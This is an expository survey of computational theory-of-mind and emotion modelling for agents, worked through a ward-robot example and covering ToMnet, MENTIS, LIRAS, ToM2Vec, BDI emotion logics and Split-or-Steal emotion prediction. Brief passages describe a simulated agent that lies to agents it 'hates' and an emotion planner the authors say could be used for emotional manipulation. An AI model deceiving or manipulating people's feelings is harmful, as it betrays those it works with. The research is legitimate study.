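Here $\tau_p$ is the recording of episode $p$, $\psi$ is a profile of the observing agent, and $f_\theta$ is a trained network. Averaging allows the number of past episodes to vary.

Training sets only the network's weights, which are the same for every agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues call these weights the general theory of mind, and the vector computed for one agent the agent-specific theory of mind. When a new nurse arrives, R can compute a vector from her first few hours without retraining, so its predictions start from what is typical of nurses and adjust to her.

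ToMnet implicitly learned that agents can hold false beliefs by observing the behaviour of agents, some of which had only a partial view of their world. It was given no rule connecting seeing with believing. On the ward, a network could similarly learn from people's movements alone that those who were out of the room when something moved tend to look for it in the old place. In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to output the agents' beliefs, which made false ones visible. This training requires the agents' actual beliefs, which researchers can get from an artificial agent but not from Ana. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) notes that the experiments used only artificial agents in simple grid worlds.

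### Learning from what others turned out to know

In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) train agents to predict what other players believe. Once a game is over, an agent runs another player's observations through its own network to find out what it would have believed in that position. It then learns to predict this belief from its own observations alone. The method is a form of simulation, since the agent uses its own network to model the other player.

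Let $S$ be the hidden state of the world and $H(i)$ everything agent $i$ has seen and done. The beliefs are then

$$B^0(i)=p(S\mid H(i)),\qquad B^l(i)=p\big(B^{l-1}(j)\mid H(i)\big)\ \text{ for } l\ge 1.$$

$B^0$ is the agent's own belief about the world, and $B^1$ is first-order theory of mind. The network represents a belief as $K$ sampled states, and a belief about a belief as $K$ sets of $K$ sampled states.

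A variant of the tiger game shows why one sample is not enough. Player 1 listens at two doors until a growl reveals where the tiger is. Player 2 hears whether there was a growl, but not from which door, and has to guess whether player 1 will open a door or keep listening. If player 2 models player 1's belief with a single sample, the sample is "left" half the time whether or not there was a growl, so it doesn't help predict what player 1 will do. With ten samples, all ten agree if player 1 is certain, but almost never do otherwise. In the experiments, agents trained with ten samples solved the game and agents trained with one failed badly. R faces the same problem if it stores only its best guess, "Ana thinks drawer 1", because it can't tell whether Ana is sure and will walk straight there, or is wavering between two drawers and may stop and ask.

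Moreno and colleagues also used a larger game, Running with Scissors, in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid and each tries to gather whatever beats the other's collection. Agents that learned to predict the opponent's hidden collection earned more than agents with the same architecture but no such training, while those that learned to predict everything the opponent did and saw performed poorly. Adding first-order beliefs helped further, but only with ten samples.

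This result favours predicting the hidden facts that matter over predicting behaviour in full. But the researchers had told the network which facts mattered, and these were easy to identify in this game. The computation required is another limit, because it grows as $(nK)^l$ for $n$ agents, $K$ samples and order $l$. With three agents and ten samples, each further order multiplies it by 30.

### Asking a language model what Ana knows

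An LLM agent, a program whose decisions come from a large language model, needs no recordings of this ward. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the methods for such agents into prompting and model-based inference. Prompting draws on what the language model already learned from text, while model-based inference builds an explicit model of the other person.

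SimToM is a two-step prompting method. R first asks the language model to work out Ana's perspective, which should include the key going into drawer 1 but not Ben's move. R then asks the model to reason and choose R's action using that perspective. A simpler prompt tells the model to consider the other agent's observations, goals and likely next actions before acting.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) tested both prompts on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With no prompt about the partner, the average score over three kitchens was 94.7. The simple prompt raised it to 96.4 and SimToM to 96.7. When the researchers gave the agent its partner's actual intention and next action, it scored 117.7, so the prompts achieved only a small part of the possible gain from knowing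 the partner's plans. Drawing three chains of reasoning and taking the majority decision, without mentioning the partner, scored 98.7, higher than either prompt.

The prompts helped more with questions. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, one player puts three ingredients into cupboards and leaves, and a second player moves them. The model must say where the first player will look. Its accuracy over 50 runs rose from 74% to 82% with the simple prompt and to 84% with SimToM. Majority voting again did best, at 88%.

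### Keeping a written record

A prompt like SimToM's keeps no record of earlier conclusions, so R may contradict what it concluded about Ana a minute ago. A researcher quoted in Stanford University (2025) found that language models did not yet have a complete or consistent mental model of the user. One remedy is to have the model write down what it attributes to each person and update the record as things happen.

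*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) builds such a record into a world model, which a program uses to predict how its surroundings will change. Most world models track only physical things, so if someone moves a woman's mug while she looks away, these models wrongly predict that she will go to the mug's new location.

Their system, MENTIS, uses existing language models without further training. It predicts which of several candidate actions a person will take. For Ana, it would work as follows:

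1. The language model turns the scene into a record with labelled fields. The physical part includes the key in drawer 2. The mental part has fields for each person's beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, preferences, norms and obligations, as well as relationships and the general atmosphere.
2. From this record the model writes a second one of what Ana can see, remember and infer. Ben's move is missing from it.
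3. The model splits each candidate action into a physical act and its meaning. Ana might call out to Ben (the act) to ask him for help (the meaning).
4. For each candidate, the model predicts the next physical state and the next mental state.
5. It scores each predicted outcome on whether it fits Ana's beliefs and goals, whether it is physically possible and whether it is socially appropriate. It can also veto an action as unsafe or illegal.
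6. A fixed rule outside the language model selects the action with the highest total.

Step 4 uses two linked predictions. With $s=(s^{phy},s^{ment})$ for the state and $a=(a^{phy},a^{ment})$ for the action,

$$T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=T^{phy}\big(s^{phy}_{t+1}\mid s^{phy}_t,s^{ment}_t,a^{phy}_t\big)\,T^{ment}\big(s^{ment}_{t+1}\mid s^{phy}_t,s^{ment}_t,a^{phy}_t,a^{ment}_t\big).$$

The physical prediction depends on the current mental state because other people's intentions affect what happens next. For example, Ben may step in when he sees which way Ana is walking. The prediction omits the meaning of an action, $a^{ment}$, because an intention has no physical effect until someone acts on it.

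In the experiments, MENTIS looked only one action ahead, so it did not have to maintain a record over a whole shift. Two other proposals address how to maintain one. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) includes a "mental inertia" term that mixes a person's earlier mental states into each new one, so the record would not show Ana as calm just because the latest event contained no sign of worry. In *Human-Oriented World Model*, the program uses its forecast of a person's state to help make its next estimate, then starts the next forecast from that revised estimate.

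### What the mental variables added

Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS on 448 short scenes in text, pictures or video. For each scene, the system had to choose a person's most likely next action from six options. They ran eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both from 2026. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of correct choices on which 100 is perfect:

| Method | Average score |
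|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 |
| Reasoning six times, majority vote | 77.9 |
| Free-form notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
| Structured physical and mental record first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
| MENTIS with physical and mental changes predicted separately | 81.5 |
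| People | 98.5 |

Full MENTIS was the best method for every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it outperformed a direct answer by 26.4 points in scenes about relations between people and by 14.0 points in scenes about objects, as would be expected if the mental variables contributed to the improvement.

Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions, partly because removing the mental part of MENTIS lowers its score by 12.1 points. That figure probably overstates the value of the structured record, because the cut-down MENTIS scores below a model that keeps no record of anyone's mind and instead reads the story, reasons six times and votes. That model can still infer what the characters think from the story, whereas the cut-down MENTIS passes only physical descriptions from one step to the next. A fairer estimate is the 4.7-point improvement from voting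 to the structured record. Simulating the outcomes added another 5.3 points, some of which may come from extra computation, since MENTIS predicts a physical and a mental outcome for each of six options.

The scoring in step 5 is also odd for a system meant to predict people, because people do inappropriate and illegal things. If a visitor is about to steal the key, the veto reduces the value of the correct prediction to zero.

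To find the weakest step in MENTIS, Fei and Zhao replaced parts of its output with the correct annotations, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score of 90.7 rose by 3.5 points with correct next states, 2.8 with a correct description of the current scene, 1.7 with a correct account of what the person could observe, and 0.7 when the system skipped splitting the actions. With all four changes, it reached 97.0. The weakest step was therefore predicting how the physical and mental states change together, though correcting it fixed only about three more scenes out of 448 than correcting the scene description did.

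The ward example shows why this step is hard. Suppose R tells Ana, in front of Ben, that the key is in drawer 2. Whether she turns round depends on whether she believes R. Ben may be embarrassed and start explaining, which would delay her and might worry her more. To predict where Ana will be in a minute, R needs to predict whether Ben will be embarrassed, which depends on whether he was close enough to hear. When MENTIS predicted physical and mental changes separately, it scored 81.5, slightly lower than the structured record without simulation. A wrong reading of the current scene also leads to wrong predictions about the next one.

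### Having the language model write a model for a solver

In MENTIS, a language model makes every prediction. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have it write a model of the situation instead, and leave the inference to a separate program. Their system, LIRAS, takes a description in words and a series of pictures, and works in four stages:

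1. A language model translates the description into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For the ward, this code would define drawers and keys, and specify what opening a drawer does.
2. The language model then writes a model of the person, with her possible goals and initial beliefs, what each action costs her and what she can see. It includes only what the case needs. If Ana could see everything, her beliefs would always match the facts and the model could leave them out.
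3. A model that can read images goes through each picture square by square and records where everything is. From the differences between pictures, LIRAS works out what the person did.
4. A solver infers her beliefs and goals from those actions by Bayesian inverse planning, the method that Baker and colleagues used for the student and the food trucks.

If the code from the first two stages doesn't run, the language model tries again. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their model by hand.

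Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's judgements of the same scenes. In one set of scenes, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way. In another, a player in a maze collects keys to reach one of several gems. The table gives correlations with the human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the middle column, the language model received the same PDDL code and model of the person but had to draw the conclusions itself:

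| What people judged | LIRAS | Without the solver | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's beliefs about the trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| The student's preferred truck | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| The value of the packages to the astronaut | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The effort of crossing each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| The player's goal, single-use keys | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| The player's goal, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

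The middle column is strong evidence for dividing the work this way. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described the situation well enough for a solver to reach human-like conclusions, but could not reach them from its own description. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3 are both old now, so the gap between LIRAS and the best language models may have narrowed. o3 was already slightly ahead of LIRAS on terrain and on two kinds of maze that the table leaves out.

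One pair of mazes shows what the solver contributes. A player walks towards a key in the top right corner. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a closer key would have worked for the other gems. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B are about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their answers when the rule changed, but the other systems still favoured B alone.

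LIRAS would need much more work before R could use it. It handles only grid-like worlds and cannot yet deal properly with people who compete. It also needs a description that lists every action a person can take, which nobody could supply for Ana.

### Predicting a partner's reasoning as vectors

ToM2Vec, a method developed by Sivakumaran and colleagues, uses vectors inside a language model to represent another agent, because a vector can represent several possibilities at once, while a sentence tends to settle on one. For example, if R writes "Ana is going to drawer 1", it leaves out the chance that she saw the move. Each agent predicts vectors about its partner from what it has seen itself, and the agents don't send each other vectors.

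During training, the agent and its partner are copies of the same model, so that their internal vectors are comparable. The partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next. The training program then picks ten of the vectors that the model produced while writing, one from the start, one from the end and eight spread evenly in between. The agent, which cannot see this reasoning, produces ten vectors $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_{10}$ of its own, and training brings them closer to the partner's vectors $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ by reducing

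$$\mathcal{L}=1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The agent receives no reward for playing well. In use, it first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input. This increases the time per decision from about 11.5 to 12.6 seconds.

In Overcooked, ToM2Vec raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7, about half the gain from giving the agent its partner's true intentions. A second version, trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words, reached only 97.6. The agent also improved by an average of 17.3 points when it played with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that it had not trained with.

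Gains in other games were more modest. The average Hanabi score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, still well below the scores of good rule-based programs. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but the difference is not statistically significant. In Decrypto, where one team sends coded clues and an opponent tries to intercept them, the agent's win rate rose from 10.4% to 14.8% as a decoder and from 87.4% to 93.5% as an interceptor.

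### Whether the belief is there, and whether it matters

A vector can predict Ana's next step without encoding a belief. If the key has nearly always been in drawer 1, Ana's movements will be the same whether she believes the key is there or goes there out of habit, so a network can learn to predict them without distinguishing the two. R needs to distinguish them because telling Ana about drawer 2 may change her belief immediately but hardly change her habit.

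One approach is to train the network on beliefs directly, as Rabinowitz and colleagues and Moreno and colleagues did. Another is to probe the network for beliefs afterwards. Sivakumaran and colleagues paused games of Overcooked and asked the agent to choose, from six possible answers, what its partner believed the agent was trying to do. The untrained model was right 41.7% of the time and ToM2Vec was right 52.3% of the time. Accuracy in predicting the partner's next action rose from 55.3% to 64.0%. They also compared vectors taken from the partner's reasoning in its actual situation, in a different kitchen, and under an instruction to sabotage the work. The vectors from the actual situation best predicted the partner's real reasoning in 98.6% of cases.

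These probes show that the vectors contain information specific to the partner. They don't show that the vectors represent beliefs separately from habits. Testing that would require changing what the partner believes while keeping its habits the same. The cupboard test comes closer to this because the right answer depends on what the first player missed, but ToM2Vec scored 88% on it, no better than majority voting with the untrained model. In the Overcooked probe, the correct answers about beliefs came from asking the partner, which is itself a language model and may not act on the beliefs it reports.

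Written beliefs have the same weakness. A language model can write "Ana thinks the key is in drawer 1" and then act as if it had not. Similarly, Llama-2 predicted its opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors but still played almost at random. The simple prompt to think about the partner improved answers in the cupboard test but lowered the score in one of the Overcooked kitchens from 90.0 to 86.7. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its ratings, they found factual errors and illogical statements even where the ratings were close to people's, so the stated reasons probably did not produce those ratings.

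Hybrid systems address this by giving the written beliefs a fixed role in the decision. Liu and colleagues describe two routes. In one, a neural network generates an answer and a symbolic component verifies it. In the other, symbolic knowledge guides the training of a network, as when DEL-ToM's checker learns from labels that a logic simulator computed. LIRAS links the two parts more tightly than a checker would, because its solver works only from the written model. If the language model leaves out the glass door, the solver will wrongly conclude that Ana missed the move, but an engineer can find and correct the omission.

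If a system keeps a written record, an engineer can also test whether an attributed belief affects its decisions by editing that belief in the record. Fei and Zhao's replacements were a test of this kind. Correcting the description of the current scene improved MENTIS's choices, so the description affects them. On the ward, the engineer could change only the entry "Ana believes the key is in drawer 1", replacing "drawer 1" with "drawer 2", and run R again. If R still interrupts her to tell her where the key is, something other than that entry is causing the interruption.

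## How emotions are represented and used in decisions

The engineer could similarly delete the entry "Ana is very worried about the key" from R's record. If R can infer her worry again from what it thinks she believes and wants, the entry saved some computing time but added no information. If R cannot infer it and makes worse decisions as a result, the model needs to represent emotions separately from beliefs and desires.

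In psychology this is an old dispute about what emotions are. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, describe one side as holding that emotions are a distinct kind of mental state, and the other as holding that they reduce, at least in part, to familiar states such as beliefs and desires. They illustrate the second position with a miniature theory of hope and fear:

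$$\text{hope}(p)=b(p)\,d(p)\ \text{ if } d(p)>0,\qquad \text{fear}(p)=|b(p)\,d(p)|\ \text{ if } d(p)<0.$$

Here $b(p)$ is how strongly a person believes that $p$ will happen, and $d(p)$ is how much she wants it, which is negative if she wants it not to happen. Hope and fear are both zero when she is certain either way. Suppose Ana's desires to get the key in time and not to miss it each have a strength of 10, and she thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it. Her hope is 8 and her fear is 2. If she finds drawer 1 empty and her estimate drops to 30%, her hope falls to 3 and her fear rises to 7. If this theory is right, R needs to store only $b$ and $d$.

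Reisenzein and colleagues also point out that BDI agents behave sensibly without emotions, so choosing actions doesn't require them. They suggest that emotions evolved because they improve on what beliefs and desires achieve alone, by supplying information, directing attention or changing the priority of goals. A designer therefore has reason to add an emotion variable only if it improves the program's decisions or its predictions of people's decisions.

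### The OCC classification

Programs that represent emotions often take their list from a theory that the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988, known as OCC. It sorts 22 emotions by what each is about. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007), in *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents*, translate it into the vocabulary of agent programs, where events become the success or failure of goals and the only objects are other agents:

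| What the emotion is about | Emotions |
|---|---|
| What an event means for someone's goals | joy, distress, hope, fear, satisfaction, disappointment, relief, fears-confirmed, happy-for, resentment, gloating, pity |
| What an agent did | pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
| An agent as such | love, hate |
| What an agent did and what came of it | gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |

Gratitude, for example, combines approval of what someone else did with pleasure at the result, while anger, its opposite, combines disapproval with displeasure. Gratitude is stronger when the action is more praiseworthy, the event less expected and the result more desirable.

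The last row matters for how R words its warning. If Ana finds drawer 1 empty, she will be distressed, but she can be angry with Ben only if she believes he moved the key. "The key is in drawer 2" and "Ben put the key in drawer 2" both tell her where to find it, but the second also gives her someone to blame. R can predict this difference if it tracks her beliefs and has a rule for anger.

### Fear as a signal to replan

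Steunebrink and colleagues want emotions to solve a practical problem. A BDI agent often has several plans that look about equally good, and its interpreter has to choose one. They argue that emotions can narrow the choice. In their logic, an agent hopes to achieve goal $\kappa$ by plan $\pi$ if it intends to do so and has committed itself to the plan. It fears failure if it also believes that the plan may not work:

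$$\text{fear}(\pi,\neg\kappa)\leftrightarrow \text{hope}(\pi,\kappa)\wedge B\langle \text{do}(\pi)\rangle\neg\kappa.$$

The agent keeps its plan while hope is stronger than fear and looks for a new one when fear is stronger. It never fears a plan whose outcome it can predict exactly, and it neither hopes nor fears when it believes failure is certain. When choosing a new plan, it prefers those that brought relief in the past and avoids those that confirmed its fears.

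The rule for replanning seems to work just as well without the emotion words. OCC treats missing a desired event as being as undesirable as the event is desirable. If we measure hope and fear as probability times desire, fear is stronger exactly when the plan is more likely to fail than succeed. A programmer could write "replan when the chance of success drops below one half" and get the same behaviour. The preference for plans that once brought relief is harder to replace because it depends on the past, although a log of how often each plan worked would contain much the same information.

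Steunebrink and colleagues warn against generalising from hope and fear, because they call it a coincidence that these two have one-line definitions and say that most of the 22 emotions in the OCC theory can't be abbreviated this way. That is a reason to give the others their own symbols, but it doesn't show that any of them can change while beliefs, goals and past events stay the same. Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that logical versions of OCC, including a later one from Steunebrink's group, in effect turn it into a theory of beliefs and desires.

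The logic in Pereira, Oliveira and Moreira's *Formal Modelling of Emotions in BDI Agents* leads to a similar conclusion. It adds "fundamental desires" to a standard BDI logic, for things as vital to an agent as its own survival. The agent fears for $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is a fundamental desire and the agent believes it could fail at the very next step:

$$\text{Fear}(\neg\varphi)\equiv \text{Bel}(\text{EX}\,\neg\varphi)\wedge\text{Fund}(\varphi),$$

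where $\text{EX}$ means "in some possible next state". Anxiety concerns ordinary desires that could fail at any later time. Self-confidence is the belief that a desire will come true however things develop.

Each emotion changes what the agent intends. A frightened agent adopts any action it believes will remove the threat, and first obtains the necessary resources if it has none. An anxious agent saves resources for later, while a self-confident one releases what it has saved and keeps its intention until its desire is fulfilled. If R modeled Ana with these rules, it would predict that she keeps the key in her pocket after using it if she is anxious, and puts it back if she is self-confident. R could use this prediction to decide where to send Ben when he next needs the key.

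However, `Fear` is only an abbreviation. Pereira and colleagues chose the notation because it is more intuitive, and they prove that a program can translate every formula of their logic into the older BDI logic with fundamental desires added. So the logic relies on a second, more urgent grade of desire and contains no separate emotional state.

### A separate store of feelings

In Jiang's *From Rational to Emotional Agents* (2007), emotion is a component of its own, next to beliefs, desires and intentions. The design is called EBDI, and its main loop works as follows:

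1. The agent collects candidate beliefs from its sensors and messages.
2. It updates its "primary" emotions, which are a quick first reaction to the news.
3. It revises its beliefs and ranks them, and its emotions affect the ranking. When memory is full, the lowest-ranked beliefs go first.
4. It generates desires and chooses intentions, and its emotions can decide between options that are otherwise equally good.
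5. It updates its "secondary" emotions, which result from this deliberation. If they have changed and there is time, it goes through steps 3 and 4 again.
6. It makes a plan and carries it out.

Jiang tested the design in Tileworld, a standard simulation in which agents push tiles into holes on a grid. Tiles and holes appear at random and later vanish. An agent can see in only one direction at a time, so it also asks other agents where to find things, and they may lie. The emotional agent keeps a number for each of the other agents, raising it when that agent's information proves correct and lowering it when the information proves false.

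Suppose the emotional agent has seen two holes, three and five steps away, and agent 1 reports a third hole two steps away. The emotional agent normally ranks the nearest hole first, but if the number for agent 1 is −2, it ranks the reported hole last. It also starts lying to agents it "hates" enough.

The emotional agent competed against two BDI agents, one that always told the truth and one that always lied. In dozens of runs, the emotional agent always filled the most holes. This is weak evidence that a separate emotional state helps, because the agent's emotion is a record of who has told the truth, and neither rival kept such a record. An ordinary BDI agent with the belief "agent 2 usually lies" would probably have done about as well. The emotional agent's own lies may also have caused its rivals to fill fewer holes.

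Jiang gives a better argument for the design in an example, but does not test it. Agent A usually refuses to help C. One day A receives a present from B, is in a good mood, and helps C. A learns nothing from the present about C or about what helping would require. A program that predicts A's choice only from beliefs and goals that bear on C's request will therefore wrongly predict a refusal, but it may predict correctly if it also stores A's mood.

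### Reading emotions off a decision in Thespian

Thespian adapts PsychSim to interactive stories. Si, Marsella and Pynadath, in *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, argue that a character that looks ahead to choose its actions has already computed nearly everything an emotion depends on. They use those values to derive five appraisals: how relevant an event is to the character's goals, whether it helps or harms them, who is accountable, how much control anyone has over the situation, and how unexpected the event was.

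Whether an event helps or harms is its motivational congruence:

$$\text{congruence}=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{|U_{\text{before}}|},$$

where $U$ is how well the character's goals are satisfied. Relevance is the size of this number without its sign. In the system's version of Little Red Riding Hood, eating someone raises the wolf's utility by 10. If the wolf is very hungry and starts from 1, the congruence is 10. If it starts from 10, the congruence is only 1.

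Dividing by the earlier utility makes sense for a hungry wolf, but it can give extremely large values when that utility is close to zero. In a test with two people making small talk, the relevance of a simple greeting was $3\times 10^{10}$, presumably because the listener's utility beforehand was almost zero. The other non-zero values in that test were below 1. A program that used relevance to decide how strongly to react would need to cap it.

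*Blame.* An agent that causes harm is fully responsible unless someone coerced it. Let $U_0$ be the agent's utility before it acted and $U(a)$ its utility after action $a$. The agent was coerced into $a^*$ if

$$U(a^*)\ge U_0\quad\text{and}\quad U(a)<U_0\ \text{ for every other action } a.$$

The program treats an agent as coerced if it could avoid a loss only by doing what it did. To find the coercer, the program checks each agent that acted since the coerced agent's previous move, to see whether the coercion would disappear if that agent had acted differently. Si and colleagues apply this to a firing squad that refuses to shoot a prisoner until the commander insists. The marksmen have no goals concerning the prisoner and face punishment for refusing, so they count as coerced. They would not have been coerced without the order, so the prisoner blames the commander. This agrees with human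 judgements that other researchers had collected about the same story.

The result depends on the marksmen not minding the killing. If shooting the prisoner also lowered their utility, every option would leave them worse off than before, and under the test they would count as uncoerced and fully responsible. A clerk who hands over money at gunpoint would also count as acting freely. Comparing the options with one another would avoid this error, since losing the money is far less bad than being shot.

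*Control.* The program goes through the possible models of the other characters, checks in which of them the victim will recover from the bad situation, and adds up their probabilities. After the wolf has eaten Granny, only the hunter can save her. She believes there is a 60% chance that the wolf will die if the hunter shoots it and a 50% chance that the hunter is nearby, so her control is

$$0.6\times 0.5=0.3.$$

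### Computing someone else's emotion

A Thespian character can run the same calculations on its model of another character. Suppose Granny is convinced that the hunter never misses. Her control is then 50%, and a hunter who knows what she believes should expect her to be calmer than she would be if she knew his success rate was 60%.

Suppose R's model gives Ana a utility of 10 while she believes the key is within reach and 4 when she believes it is missing. When she opens drawer 1, R predicts a congruence of $(4-10)/10=-0.6$. If R used its own beliefs by mistake, it would predict 0, because it already knew the drawer was empty. R should also use Ana's beliefs to predict whom she will blame. If a supervisor forced Ben to clear out drawer 1 and Ana doesn't know, R should expect her to be angry with Ben, even though R would blame the supervisor.

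These results depend on how far ahead an agent looks, as well as on its beliefs and goals. In the small-talk test, a listener who looked one step ahead found the greeting irrelevant, while one who looked two steps ahead found it relevant because it could lead to a conversation. So R also needs to estimate how far ahead Ana is thinking, which may not be very far when she is worried. Thespian uses only the most probable model of the other character, and this shortcut can mislead R about feelings, as it can about the drawers.

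In the version Si and colleagues describe, emotions have no effect on decisions. Characters choose by what the paper calls "cold" reasoning and react emotionally to what has happened. The system shows that a program can compute appraisals without storing them separately, but emotions play no part in its decisions, so it can't show whether they improve them. It also doesn't specify which combination of the five appraisals amounts to guilt or envy.

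### Predicting feelings in Split or Steal

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, learned that last step from data, using the final round of the British game show Golden Balls. Two players promise each other in front of an audience to share a pot of money, and then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would have no reason to split, yet players on the show do so about half the time.

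The model predicts how a player, Arthur, will feel when the choices are revealed, and it does this in three steps.

*From the choice to preferences.* The model assumes that Arthur cares to some degree about money, about not getting more than the other player, and about not getting less. If nobody were watching, the value of choosing $a_1$ would be

$$E[U(a_1)]=\sum_{a_2}\pi(a_2)\big[\omega_M\,\nu(\text{money}-m_0)-\omega_A\,\nu(\text{ahead})-\omega_D\,\nu(\text{behind})\big].$$

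$\pi(a_2)$ is the probability Arthur assigns to the other player's choice, $m_0$ is what he expected to win before he saw the pot, and "ahead" and "behind" are how much more or less he gets than the other player. The weights $\omega$ measure how much he cares about each, and $\nu$ makes each extra dollar count for less. Because there is an audience, the full model adds three terms for reputation, since Arthur also predicts and cares about what people will infer about his weights from his choice. To predict his feelings, an observer therefore needs to represent what Arthur believes the audience will believe about him, which requires second-order theory of mind.

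Better choices are more likely but not certain, as in the formula for imperfect choosers in the section on probabilities. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer a player's motives and expectations from their choice. If Arthur splits, he probably cares less about money, dislikes taking advantage of people, and expected the other player to split as well. People drew much the same conclusions when Houlihan and colleagues asked them to judge a player from a single choice.

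*From preferences to appraisals.* Once the other player's choice is known, the model computes how much Arthur got of what he values, how far this differs from what he expected, and how much better or worse he would have done if he or the other player had chosen differently. It does this separately for money, fairness and reputation. It also computes how unexpected the other player's choice was, which brings the total to 19 appraisals.

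*From appraisals to emotion words.* The researchers showed 554 people games with different pots and outcomes and asked how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. The model learned weights for each emotion from these answers, and many of the weights are zero. Gratitude, for example, increases with the amount won and when the other player could have taken the money but chose not to.

The researchers then tested the model on 20 players whom they introduced with a photograph and a short description, such as "Software engineer at Google". Another 1,512 people predicted these players' emotions. The model received people's ratings of what each player valued and expected. The table gives its agreement with the predictions, where 1 is perfect, and compares it with two reduced versions:

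| Model | Agreement on all predictions | Agreement on how each player differs from a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Does not use the player's choice to infer preferences | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Considers only money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The right-hand column is the better test, because a model can score well on the middle column by getting broad patterns right, such as winners being happier than losers. Only the full model had much success in predicting how the players' emotions would differ. When an engineer and a city councillor had both split and lost everything, it inferred that the engineer minded more about ending up behind and predicted more envy for the engineer, as people did. Even so, 0.439 is only moderate agreement, partly because people disagreed with one another about these differences.

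The money-only version failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as one might expect. It also did poorly on joy, because people expected a player who split and got half the pot to be about as happy as one who stole and got all of it.

These results are good evidence that people's predictions about feelings follow from beliefs and preferences, at least for reactions to a single event. They don't show what players actually feel, because Houlihan and colleagues modeled people's intuitive theory of emotion without testing whether it is accurate. If people tend to overestimate guilt, the model will too. The researchers also left out hope and fear because they studied only reactions to a known outcome, so their results don't cover Ana's worry about a key she hasn't yet found.

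### Choosing an action for how it will make someone feel

If R can predict feelings, it can also choose actions that bring them about. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, used the Split or Steal model for this without retraining it. The planner takes a target emotion, runs the model on every change it could make to the game, and applies the rule for imperfect choosers to the results, so that it picks change $I$ with probability

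$$\Pr(I)\propto e^{\beta\,E[e\mid I]},$$

where $E[e\mid I]$ is the predicted strength of the emotion and $\beta$ does the work of $\lambda$ in the earlier formula.

Suppose R wants Ana to feel relieved and predicts a relief of 0.7 if it tells her where the key is, 0.6 if it puts the key back in drawer 1, and 0.2 if it does nothing. With $\beta=5$, it would choose these three actions with probabilities of about 59%, 36% and 5%. A ward assistant doesn't need to imitate human inconsistency, so it would tell her where the key is.

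In the first experiment, 300 people saw the result of a game and were asked to make one player feel an emotion, such as envy or pride, more strongly. They could change that player's choice, the opponent's, or neither. The model's probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version based only on money and 0.12 for one that ignored the target emotion. In the second experiment, 250 people designed a whole game to produce the emotion, and the correlations were 0.78 for the full model, 0.16 for the money-only version and 0.40 for the version that ignored the target emotion. Chen and colleagues kept the value of $\beta$ from the first experiment instead of adjusting the model to fit the new data. The clearest mismatch was that people nearly always chose a large pot, whatever the emotion, while the model gave large and small pots similar probabilities for some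 emotions.

The model was built for prediction but also works for planning, which is some evidence that it captures how people reason about feelings. This is weaker evidence about whether people represent emotions separately, because the planner uses only the predicted strength of the emotion, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a black box with no beliefs or desires could in theory give the same results. The planner will also find ways to cause guilt as readily as relief, so it could be used for emotional manipulation.

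### Ambiguous faces, lasting moods and different cultures

*Expressions.* R sees Ana frown, and she may be worried or concentrating. Suppose R considered both equally likely before the frown, and people frown 60% of the time when worried and 30% when concentrating. The probability that she is worried is then two thirds. If R also knew that she had just found drawer 1 empty, and so gave worry a probability of 0.9 before seeing her face, the frown raises this to about 0.95. Most of R's confidence then comes from knowing what happened and what she wanted. A model that derives emotions from beliefs and goals uses this information automatically, while a separate emotion store can use it only if the designer connects the store to Ana's beliefs.

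Houlihan and colleagues describe earlier research on the reverse inference, in which people use someone's reaction to an event to work out what that person wanted and expected. A smile suggests that the person wanted the event, and wide eyes suggest that they did not expect it. If R doesn't know whether Ana saw the move, a startled look at the empty drawer is good evidence that she did not. To use this evidence, R must represent surprise, at least temporarily, to connect Ana's expression with her beliefs.

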